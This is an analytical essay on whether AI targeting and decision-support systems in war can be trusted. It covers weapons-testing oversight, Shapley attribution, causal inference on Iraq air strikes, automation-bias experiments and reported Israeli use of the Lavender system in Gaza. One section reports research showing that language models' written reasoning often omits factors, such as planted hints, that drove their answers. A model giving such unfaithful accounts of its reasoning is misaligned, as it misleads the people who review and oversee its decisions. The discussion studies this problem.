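The Pentagon's independent office for testing weapons, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), lost nearly 100 civilian posts after Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered deep cuts in May 2025. He argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed weapons delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes the GAO's warning that troops could receive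 weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

Oversight is especially thin where the Pentagon buys new technology quickly. As of February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). Congress and the public can also see less of DOT&E's work. The office removed all its public reports from its website, and in August two lawmakers wrote to demand an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

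*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. IAPS points out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision support systems. A commander who wants an independent opinion of a model therefore has fewer people to ask than in early 2025, while many more people are using such models. This evidence does not show how well anyone has tested Maven.

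### What would settle the question

Armies could answer much of this question for object recognition with methods they already have. They could give independent testers recent video from each region where they use a model, have people label it without seeing the model's output, and publish error rates by type of object and terrain. To learn whether Maven makes strikes safer, auditors with security clearance would need a list of the strikes that used it. They could compare these with other strikes carried out under the same rules in the same area and period, and have investigators assess each strike without knowing whether it used Maven.

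A model that scores people would need a trial before anyone acted on its scores. An agency could freeze the model, seal its scores, and have investigators who hadn't seen them look into some people with high scores and some with low ones. Human analysts could judge the same people for comparison. If the model clearly did better than the analysts in several places over several months, insisting on a human explanation would mean accepting more mistakes. But an agency might not find enough couriers for such a trial, and the war might change before the trial ended. Nobody could then show that the scores were reliable enough to justify a strike, although they could still help analysts decide whom to investigate.

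## Can explainable or causal models supply the missing reasons?

When an army cannot test a model well enough to rely on its scores, it can still look for the reasons behind them. Engineers can calculate how much each input contributed to a score, or build a model simple enough for an officer to read. These methods show what the model does. Explaining why a pattern exists and what would change it requires causal research, which is harder to do in a war than almost anywhere else.

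### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution is a calculation that divides a model's score among its inputs. The best-known method comes from Lloyd Shapley, an economist who worked out in 1953 how to share a game's winnings fairly among players who had contributed different amounts. In a model, the inputs take the place of the players and the score takes the place of the winnings. Input *i* receives

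$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the score when the model has only the inputs in *S*. The term in square brackets is the amount that *i* adds to that group's score. The fraction weights the groups so that the result is an average over every order in which the inputs could be added.

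Suppose a model scores a man on two signals. Signal A is that he often changes SIM cards, and signal B is that he spends many nights in other cities. The score is 0.1 with neither signal, 0.3 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 0.8 with both. Adding A first raises the score by 0.2, and adding it after B raises the score by 0.4, so A is assigned the average, 0.3. Adding B first raises the score by 0.3, and adding it after A raises the score by 0.5, so B is assigned 0.4. The two shares add up to 0.7, which is the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

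These two numbers don't show that part of the effect comes from combining the signals, which an analyst would want to know. Separately, the signals add 0.2 and 0.3, but together they add 0.7. Shapley's method splits the extra 0.2 equally between them.

The result also depends on what the software puts in place of a missing signal, since most models cannot run with a blank. If the man spends eight nights a month away from home, his travel may account for much of his score when the software compares him with an average resident, but none of it when the software compares him with an average travelling salesman. Both calculations are correct, but an officer who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

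Even a perfect attribution describes only the model. It can show that the score rose because the man changes SIM cards, but not that couriers change SIM cards more than other people do, or why they would. If the model has learned a false pattern, the attribution will report that pattern accurately without showing that it is false. At the fuel depot, it would have listed the place and the hour but not the curfew.

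Attribution can still help people find such mistakes. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied Shapley's formula to eight models that recognise military targets in radar images. They used a standard collection of images from the 1990s that shows ten types of target on flat grassland, and divided each image into the target, its shadow and the ground around it. The models identified between 93% and 98% of the test images correctly. Yet the ground accounted for between 27% and 50% of the attribution, and in four of the models it accounted for more than the target did.

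A model could score well by learning the ground, even though grass is not real evidence of what kind of vehicle is standing on it, because each type stood on slightly different ground and the test scenes were much like the training scenes. When Li and colleagues evened out the contrast between targets and ground, the ground contributed less to the models' predictions, but the larger models still used its texture. A follow-up, *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023), put the ground's contribution at 56% in one model, though it called the Shapley value, the measure it used, a rough estimate.

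The attribution revealed a weakness that the accuracy figures did not show. It helped because everyone already knew that grass was irrelevant. In a model that scores people from 80 features of their phone records, nobody may know which features are irrelevant.

### Reasons written by a language model

A large language model can explain its answer in fluent sentences, which resemble a commander's reasons much more than a row of numbers does. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if the steps it describes match the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) points out that this process is hard to observe directly, so researchers look for inconsistent behaviour instead. For example, a model may answer yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, and give a plausible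 argument each time.

In another test, researchers add a hint to a question and, if it changes the model's answer, check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason at length often mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. Such models are more faithful than those that answer without reasoning first, but still far from perfect.

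The same test would work on a target list. Suppose the file on a building contains a colonel's note calling it a headquarters, and a language model's output also labels it a headquarters, with an antenna on the roof given as the reason. An analyst could delete the note and run the model again. If the building is no longer labeled a headquarters, the note had influenced the answer and the explanation omitted it. *Position* (2026) describes a complementary check, in which researchers change the factor presented as decisive in the explanation. Here the analyst would delete the antenna from the file and see whether the answer changed.

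*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning varies with the model and the task. Good results on exam questions may therefore not carry over to intelligence files. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. In other cases, a model keeps producing reasoning long after it has settled on its answer.

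An unfaithful explanation may still contain a good reason. If the antenna exists and only headquarters in that area have one, the commander can cite it, even if the model selected the building for some other reason. But the explanation would mislead an investigator who wants to know why the system selected that building. Armed forces should therefore treat the explanation as a list of claims to check rather than a record of how the system reached its answer.

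### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist behind the husky heatmaps, thinks that when the stakes are high, people should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If the explanation matches in 90% of cases, the user does not know whether the case at hand is among the other 10%.

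A readable model can be about as accurate as an opaque one, although many engineers assume it will be much less accurate. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS may use more than 130 items of information, but Rudin's group found that a list of three rules, using only age, sex and number of past offences, predicted new arrests about as accurately.

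In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues compared several models on the records of pneumonia patients. In pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, their readable model gave the higher risk to the patient who died about 86% of the time, compared with about 85% for a random forest. The readable model also graphed each factor's effect, so doctors could spot and correct the misleading link between asthma and low risk.

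Images are harder, because a pixel means nothing by itself. In 2019 Rudin and colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of an image, such as the head or a wing, with stored examples. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks. Other researchers later showed that the network could treat two patches as similar when they looked quite different to a person, so its comparisons were harder to understand than they seemed.

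Phone records resemble court and hospital records more than they resemble pictures, which suggests that a courier model people can read might lose little accuracy. In the SKYNET experiment, the random forest raised far fewer false alarms than the NSA's simpler first method, but this is weak evidence against readable models because the first method only averaged the couriers' features. A fairer test would compare the forest with the best short list of rules that software could find.

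A readable model is easier to question, but its rules are still correlations. A court cannot tell from the three rules about arrests whether young men commit more crimes or the police watch them more closely, which it would need to know to reduce crime.

### Seeing and doing

A causal graph is a diagram in which each factor is a point and an arrow points from each cause to its effect. For the household barometer, arrows run from air pressure to both the needle and the storm, but none runs from the needle to the storm.

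Statisticians write $P(Y \mid X)$ for the probability of *Y* in cases where *X* happened. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced $P(Y \mid do(X))$ for the probability of *Y* if someone made *X* happen. For example, a storm is likely when a barometer's needle drops by itself, but pushing the needle down doesn't make a storm more likely.

A commander deciding whether to order air strikes needs the second kind of probability. In an invented example, an army has records from 200 districts. Before any strikes, 100 were tense and 100 were quiet, and the army then struck some of each.

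| Districts | Attacks after strikes | Attacks without strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tense | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| 100 quiet | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All 200 | 42 of 100 (42%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

In both tense and quiet districts, attacks were less common after strikes. But the army mostly struck tense districts, where attacks were more likely anyway, so the totals in the bottom row make it look as if strikes provoke attacks. In a causal graph, arrows would run from tension to both strikes and attacks.

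To remove the effect of tension, an analyst can estimate what would have happened if the army had struck every district, and then if it had struck none. With *z* standing for the level of tension, the formula is

$$P(Y \mid do(X))=\sum_z P(Y \mid X,z)\,P(z)$$

Half the districts were tense and half quiet, so the estimated chance of an attack with strikes is half of 50% plus half of 10%, or 30%. Without strikes, it is half of 60% plus half of 20%, or 40%. On these figures, strikes reduce the chance of an attack by 10 percentage points, although in the raw totals the attack rate was 14 points higher with strikes.

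The analyst cannot tell from the table alone whether to make this adjustment. Suppose the army had measured tension a week after the strikes, and the strikes had made districts tense. Adjusting for tension would then hide part of the harm the strikes did. If nothing else influenced both strikes and attacks, the right figures would be the original 42% and 28%. The same numbers can therefore support opposite decisions, depending on whether tension led to the strikes or the strikes led to tension.

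### Why war data seldom meet the conditions

The adjusted figures are correct only under several assumptions. One is that nothing except tension influenced both where the army struck and where attacks followed. If the army held back in tense districts where it had few informants, and insurgents were strongest in those districts, strikes would look more effective than they were. Another assumption is that the army struck some districts and spared others at each level of tension. If it had struck every tense district, there would be no record of what happens in a tense district without strikes.

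Hidden causes are a particular danger when software searches war records for patterns and labels them causal. *Mining for Causal Relationships* (2015) searched data on Islamic State and found that whenever infantry operations in Tikrit coincided with a surge in executions, a surge in roadside bombs followed. The normal probability of such a bomb surge was 19%. The study compared this rule with 1,180 others and called the relationship "highly causal". Yet it suggested that a surge in bombs might reflect orders from senior commanders. The same orders could have produced the infantry operations and the executions, in which case stopping either would not have prevented the bombs.

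The calculation also assumes that a strike in one district does not affect attacks in another. This is rarely true, because insurgents can travel between districts. Kresin et al. (2026), in *Causal inference for spatiotemporal point processes in the presence of outcome spillover*, warn that standard methods that ignore such effects can seriously mislead policymakers. *Exhaustive adjustment-set selection and causal effects for distribution-valued outcomes* (2026) uses a method that assumes there are no such effects, and acknowledges that this assumption would be untenable for air strikes in Iraq.

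Mukaigawara, Imai and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal Causal Inference with Arbitrary Spillover and Carryover Effects*, tried to avoid the problem. They used declassified US records of insurgent attacks and 3,159 air strikes in Iraq from February 2007 to July 2008. They modelled where strikes fell each day and estimated how many attacks would have followed a heavier or lighter pattern of strikes across the country, rather than comparing bombed districts with unbombed ones. Their method allows any strike to affect attacks anywhere and on later days.

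Mukaigawara and colleagues found that heavier bombing increased insurgent attacks, the opposite of the result in the invented example. The increase became statistically significant after seven to ten days of intensified strikes and was largest around US bases and units with many vehicles. Strikes on homes and other civilian buildings were no more likely to lead to attacks than strikes on military targets. The researchers infer that insurgents attacked to show that they could still fight, rather than to avenge civilians.

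The result depends on a correct model of why strikes fell where they did. If commanders bombed places because secret intelligence warned of coming attacks, and the model omitted this, some attacks that would have happened anyway would be counted as effects of the strikes. The finding about civilians is weaker still. News reports and a casualty database linked only 3.5% of the strikes to civilian casualties, although satellite images showed civilian structures at more than 15% of the targets. The researchers therefore relied mainly on the images, which show what kind of place a bomb hit but not who died there.

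### What causal knowledge adds to a target

Predicting the effect of a strike requires causal knowledge, but identifying a target usually does not. A model can identify a missile launcher from its shape, its heat or the crew standing next to it, because these features need only correlate with the launcher's presence.

Causal knowledge helps here mainly by showing when a pattern will hold. In the radar images, a vehicle's shape produces its echo, so much of that pattern should hold on different ground. But the vehicles and the grass went together only because of where people had parked each vehicle for the photographs, so that pattern would break as soon as somebody parked it elsewhere. Even a causal pattern has limits, because a target's radar signature changes with the conditions in which the radar records it, as Li and colleagues note.

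A written reason of the kind missing at the fuel depot would be enough for this, so an analyst does not need a complete causal model. The written reason would need testing too.

### Results from American research programmes

US defence agencies have tried to build causal models on a much larger scale. Defense One's *Can the Military Make a Prediction Machine?* describes Big Mechanism, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started with cancer biology. The programme's manager, Paul Cohen, wanted computers to piece together causes and effects from more research papers than any person could read. He argued that causal models could suggest interventions and new experiments, and that researchers could check the models' predictions against existing data. Other programmes kept looking for useful correlations. The intelligence agencies' research arm ran one that forecast protests in Mexico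 in 2012 from public internet data, but critics noted that such methods missed the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

A causal model of a real society is hard to check because nobody has a list of the true causes. DARPA's Ground Truth programme therefore used four simulated worlds whose programmers knew every causal link. The worlds represented city life, a financial system, a disaster and an international conflict. Research teams could collect data and run experiments in each world. They then had to explain its causes, predict what would happen and prescribe actions to reach a goal.

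*What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports that no team identified more than 27% of the true causal links in any simulated world, and that at most 43% of the links a team proposed were real. Collecting more data did little to improve the results. The teams were social scientists and data specialists who had far better access to their simulated worlds than any army has to an enemy's society.

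How many of the causes a team knew also explained little by itself, about 1% of the variation in how well teams predicted and 9% of the variation in how well they prescribed. Naugle and colleagues found a larger effect when they combined it with measures of each world's complexity, but they had only 18 results to analyse and more than twenty factors to choose from, so this could be a coincidence. The teams also said that their prediction software had largely not used what they had learned about causes.

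In the simulated city, two teams got every prescription right in the last two rounds, although neither had found more than 17% of the causal links. One of them got only 4% of its predictions right in one of those rounds. The tests were too different for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that people can choose a good action without understanding the whole system, especially if they can try things out. An army can rarely experiment this way, and its mistakes have real consequences.

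### Reasoning towards the best explanation

Even if nobody can model an enemy's society well, commanders need some basis for judging forecasts and plans. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, argues that past performance is a poor basis. Pfaff, a retired Army colonel and philosopher, accepts test records for software that recognises tanks, because an operator can check the picture. But no commander can check in advance whether a plan will work, and the outcome may not show whether the plan was a good choice, because a failed plan may have been the best available and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff also thinks a good record offers little assurance in a new situation.

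Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. More data can help solve a puzzle, such as the type of a vehicle, but a mystery, such as an enemy's intention, may remain uncertain however much data an army collects. For mysteries, Pfaff recommends abduction, which means reasoning from a surprising observation to the most plausible explanation. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published by the CIA, calls abduction the most commonly used type of inference in intelligence.

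In Pfaff's opening example, software detects armoured vehicles in a valley, spaced too far apart for defence and too irregularly for an attack. The staff consider whether the formation is a feint or protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit one explanation better than the other, and revise their view as evidence arrives.

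If an investigator applied this method to a suspected courier, it could produce the kind of reason that critics of correlation want. If the man is a salesman, shopkeepers along his route should know him and he should be carrying stock, whereas a courier may stop at houses where he has nothing to sell. By checking these things, the investigator would learn something about the man himself and would have used the score only to start the inquiry.

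Pfaff wants armies to judge the people and the software together, by how well they fit their operating environment. Representational fit covers how well the system shows the situation, including its accuracy, whether it gives the right amount of detail, and whether users can see what is uncertain. It also covers the system's power use and radio signals, which could reveal its position. Inferential fit covers the explanations. Staff would score competing hypotheses against the evidence, check them against what they already know, and ask whether the best one is strong enough to act on. Output and adaptability fit covers whether decisions turn out well and whether the system improves with feedback. Staff would score every measure again in each cycle and follow the trend.

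The monograph sets no passing scores for these measures and reports no trial of them. Several also depend on past performance. For example, Pfaff would judge anomaly detection by counting false alarms and misses, which requires knowing the right answers. The framework therefore cannot replace reliability testing, and Pfaff presents it as a complement. Pfaff may also underrate how much a track record can show about forecasts. If events that a system rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time over several hundred forecasts, a commander would have some reason to take its next forecast seriously, at least while conditions stayed similar.

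Plausible explanations can also be false. The observers in Kabul had one that seemed to fit everything the driver did. Listing rival hypotheses would have helped only if somebody had seriously looked for evidence that he was an aid worker. Pfaff also recommends designing for "cognitive resonance", a measure of how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. A high value might mean that the system's reasoning is sound, or that its output repeats what the commander already believes. Pfaff warns elsewhere that judging output by experience can reinforce bias.

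Pfaff leaves the question of accountability open. If commanders must answer for everything they should have known, they may avoid systems they cannot fully understand. If they must answer only for what they could know, they may use a system's opacity to hide their own failures.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could test explanation methods on models with known faults. They could train a model to rely on the background of an image, or on one feature of a phone record, and ask people who do not know about the fault to find it using the explanation. For language models, they could plant misleading notes in realistic intelligence files and count how often the model's written reasons mention them. These experiments would show whether an explanation describes the model correctly, but not whether it improves human decisions.

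An agency could easily measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model. It could give two teams the same training data and ask one to build the most accurate model it can and the other to build the best model that an officer can read on one page. Testers would then compare the two models on later data from another province. If the readable model did about as well, the agency would have little excuse for using the opaque one.

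Causal claims need experiments or something close to them. An army could not ethically pick bombing targets at random, but it could randomize between two patrol routes that officers consider equally good. Researchers could also study strikes that bad weather cancelled, provided they accounted for the weather's effect on insurgents. They should publish their predictions before the results come in, and compare the causal models with ones that only extend past patterns. If the causal models did better in new places, commanders would have a reason to use them when choosing actions.

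Military exercises could be used to test Pfaff's proposal, because the team playing the enemy can write down its real intentions in advance. Some staffs would use software that offers competing explanations, and others would get only a score. Judges could then compare how often each group understood the enemy's plan, and check whether higher ratings for fit went with better judgement. If they did not, the three measures would give commanders little reason to trust a system.

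## Do human reviewers catch a model's errors, and does interface design help?

All three views rely on a person who can overrule the model. The critics accept a score as a lead if somebody then finds a separate reason to act. Reliabilists want a handler who knows when to distrust the system, and writers who blame organisations want reviewers with enough time and authority. In experiments, reviewers often overrule wrong advice, but far from always, and some interface designs help them more than others. Almost none of this evidence comes from people choosing real targets.

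Reviewers can make two opposite mistakes. The first, automation bias, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) partly blames an established habit of leaving the system on its automated settings. The second, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of an American ship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By its account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overrode it.

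### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the wings and tail, and practised on five pictures. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten more pictures, with part of it hidden. After most answers they received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They were told that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

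People changed their answers in 23% of the trials with advice. Random advice contradicts the first answer about half the time, so people switched in nearly half of the disagreements. When the advice came from AI, those who knew least about AI switched 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

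These figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure influence rather than error. The participants had also identified only 53% of the practice pictures correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, which people could answer by looking carefully, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the civilians in 18.2%. These estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while the civilians' rate barely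 changed.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants commanders to pay attention to test records, but the cadets were responding only to a sentence on the screen. In the experiment, that sentence was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Officers who respond the same way in a war will benefit only if the sentence they read is true.

Military training may explain why the cadets did better than the civilians, but the cadets also took the survey three years later, when chatbots were much more common. They were students answering a 12-minute survey, so their results may not apply to officers many hours into a shift. The design could not test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alert.

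Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44% of the cadets' trials, but that figure probably includes many cadets who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. Only about half of the trials included correct advice, so the cadets would otherwise have had to reject nearly all of it.

### Answering before the machine does

Participants in both experiments had to answer before they saw any advice. With targeting software, a reviewer usually sees a name only after a model has flagged it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested experts in this position by having 27 radiologists assess mammograms that already carried a suggestion, supposedly from AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Mammograms and aircraft are too different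 for a comparison with the earlier experiments to show how much of this drop came from seeing the suggestion first.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. All three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and the benefit was greatest for people who enjoy thinking hard.

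Giving an answer before seeing the AI's can also make people less willing to change their minds. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that people are less likely to adopt an AI's answer when they are more confident. In an exploratory analysis of 206 cases, drawn from 27 participants, in which the participant's answer differed from the AI's, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. This would be useful if confident people were usually right, but the observers in Kabul were confident and wrong.

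### Explanations that persuade too well

An explanation is supposed to help a reviewer notice when a model has a bad reason, but it can also make the advice more persuasive. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that when an AI disagreed with people who were new to AI and read a written explanation, they dropped their own choice in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right. They did so in 73.3% of cases where it was wrong, so the explanations hardly helped them tell good advice from bad.

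Across all types of explanation, wrong advice misled users with AI experience in 32.3% of cases and newcomers in 40.2%. But experienced users who read written explanations also accepted correct advice only 51.1% of the time, so they were misled less often partly because they were harder to persuade.

Reviewers may do better with the underlying evidence than with a fluent summary of it. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI less used the evidence more, and those who trusted it more used its explanations more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations were weak and don't show that giving people evidence makes them more sceptical.

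*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a later account of the experiment, reports that, overall, people who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often. But within each group that saw the same kind of explanation, people who trusted it more tended to follow its advice less often. The overall correlation may therefore reflect differences between the groups, like the misleading totals in the table of bombed districts.

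### What intelligence analysts say they need

Researchers who study working intelligence analysts have mostly interviewed them rather than tested them. In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) asked people in the field to recall incidents in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI tool. Participants most often mentioned how well the tool performed and how well they could understand it. These answers show what wins analysts' trust, but not whether the tools deserved it.

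The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, has published two studies. The first, which UKAuthority summarises, found that machine learning could help analysts decide what to read first, that explanations of such systems tended to be mathematical, and that analysts' use of the results depended heavily on their working environment. For example, an analyst choosing which of 500 intercepted calls to hear first may need only a ranking, while one who must tell a minister what a call means needs much more than that.

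The second study, from CETaS (2024), looked at how to present intelligence produced with AI to senior decision-makers. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned it, and the research took seven months across several government bodies (techUK, 2024). The study recommended presenting technical information in layers, so that a minister gets a plain assessment and a specialist can look up the details. This seems sensible, but neither study measured whether analysts caught more errors as a result.

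### Twenty seconds a name

The best-known account of human review in a real war is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), about a system that reportedly rated people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that the army relied almost completely on the system in the first weeks of the war, when it marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the report, the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

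If that rate held for all 37,000 people, the system wrongly marked 3,700. The error estimate reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred people Lavender selected. It also depends on who counts as a militant, and one of Abraham's sources complained that the training data included civil defence workers.

Common Dreams relays an officer's claim that most of the errors involved militants who had given their phones to someone else. Checking that the target was a man would catch the mistake if the militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother. So if both claims are true, the 20-second check would have missed many of the errors the officers knew about.

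The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describe Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence. They say that a person's inclusion in it cannot be the only basis for an attack, and that an analyst must identify the target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it before a commander decides whether to strike. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

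In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the lawyer Woodcock and the computer scientist Rehak describe such a system. They say its software scores everyone by how closely their data resemble those of a few confirmed militants, and anyone above a chosen threshold becomes a target. Their description relies at least partly on journalists' investigations, so it is not fully independent of the earlier reports.

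The IDF describe what the rules require, while the officers describe what they did, so both could be right about the review. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and attribute the results to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. On the other side, the 2026 documentary *NAZA* draws on 24 anonymous members of Israel's military and intelligence services, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). More witnesses make the accounts harder to dismiss, but outsiders cannot tell how typical the witnesses' units were.

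Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that when approval takes seconds, a human signature gives very little information about who is being killed or why. That would be true even if Lavender were only a database, and a 20-second review of a list analysts compiled by hand would be no better.

### A thousand names and twenty reviewers

Workload limits how carefully reviewers can check each target. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 targets in a day and an army has 20 reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift. (The staffing is invented.) Without breaks, they have 240 hours in total, or about 14 minutes per target. If a proper check takes two hours, checking all 1,000 takes 2,000 hours, which requires about 167 reviewers.

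With 20 reviewers, the army could check 120 targets properly and not strike the other 880, or check all 1,000 quickly. Suppose 10% of the proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers catch 20% of the errors with quick checks and 80% with proper checks. If they reject no correct targets, they would approve 980 targets after quick checks, of which 80 (about 8%) would be wrong. After proper checks, they would approve about 110, of which about two (2%) would be wrong. Commanders under pressure may still prefer quick checks because proper checks would leave the army far fewer targets to strike.

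The real numbers can be nearly as large. Ben Daniel cites the Israeli army's statement that it attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days of the war, about 430 a day. Spending two hours reviewing each target would have required 72 reviewers working 12-hour shifts, and more if they also checked targets that the army then rejected. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 2,160 targets in a shift.

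Hiring more reviewers solves only part of the problem. Finding out who is in a house may require a drone overhead for two hours, and the army may not have enough drones to keep up with its reviewers.

### A screen for checking the house

A better screen cannot create time, but it can direct a reviewer's attention to what matters. In the earlier example of the house that a family had moved into after an armed group left, the analyst saw only a score based on old phone records. A more useful screen might have looked like this:

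| Part of the screen | Entry for the house |
|---|---|
| Age and source of the data | Newest phone record is 31 days old; supplied by the telephone company |
| Precision in this setting | Not tested here. In another city, with records up to a week old, 88 of every 100 flagged houses were correct |
| Evidence against | Yesterday's drone video shows children in the yard |
| Shared sources | All three phone alerts come from the same set of records |
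| Not known | Who has slept in the house since the last phone record |
| Reviewer's reason | Blank; the file cannot go to the legal adviser until the analyst fills it in |

The date in the first row might have saved the family, because nobody else involved in the strike had noticed how old the records were. No published experiment seems to have tested whether showing dates helps people who review targets. The case for showing them rests on past mistakes, such as the outdated maps in the Minab strike, and on how easy they are to add. But the software may show when someone uploaded a file rather than when the phones were in the house. Reviewers will also learn to ignore a warning about old data if nearly every file carries one.

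Precision in the present setting is the share of such flags that have been right in similar conditions, which an analyst can't learn from a bare score. Counts are also easier to reason with than probabilities. In 1998 Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors diagnostic problems in both forms. The doctors reached the right conclusion 46% of the time with numbers of patients and 10% with probabilities. The main difficulty is that the accurate entry will often be "not tested here". A high figure can also make reviewers less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate assistance than with assistance of varying accuracy.

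Showing reviewers evidence against a model's conclusion is meant to counter confirmation bias, which contributed to the Kabul strike. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a version of this on members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. The software showed arguments against its advice when a user's trust was high and arguments for it when trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. However, software can only present objections found in its data, so it would have missed the curfew at the fuel depot. A weak objection might even convince the reviewer that there are no stronger ones.

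Listing shared sources keeps a reviewer from counting the same evidence more than once. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019) found that many people double-count overlapping information, although most of them can do the arithmetic needed to avoid it. Directing their attention to the overlap changed their conclusions considerably. The participants were estimating numbers, not assessing targets, but the mistake is the same. The list will still miss any overlap that arose before the data reached the system.

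The row for what is not known is included because reviewers may take a blank space to mean that there are no doubts. In *Show me the evidence*, some participants who saw the sources of the AI's uncertainty said they used them to "judge when to trust the system less". This is their own account of what they did and doesn't show how many errors they avoided. Somebody also has to anticipate a gap before it can be listed, and the row could easily turn into standard wording that appears on every file.

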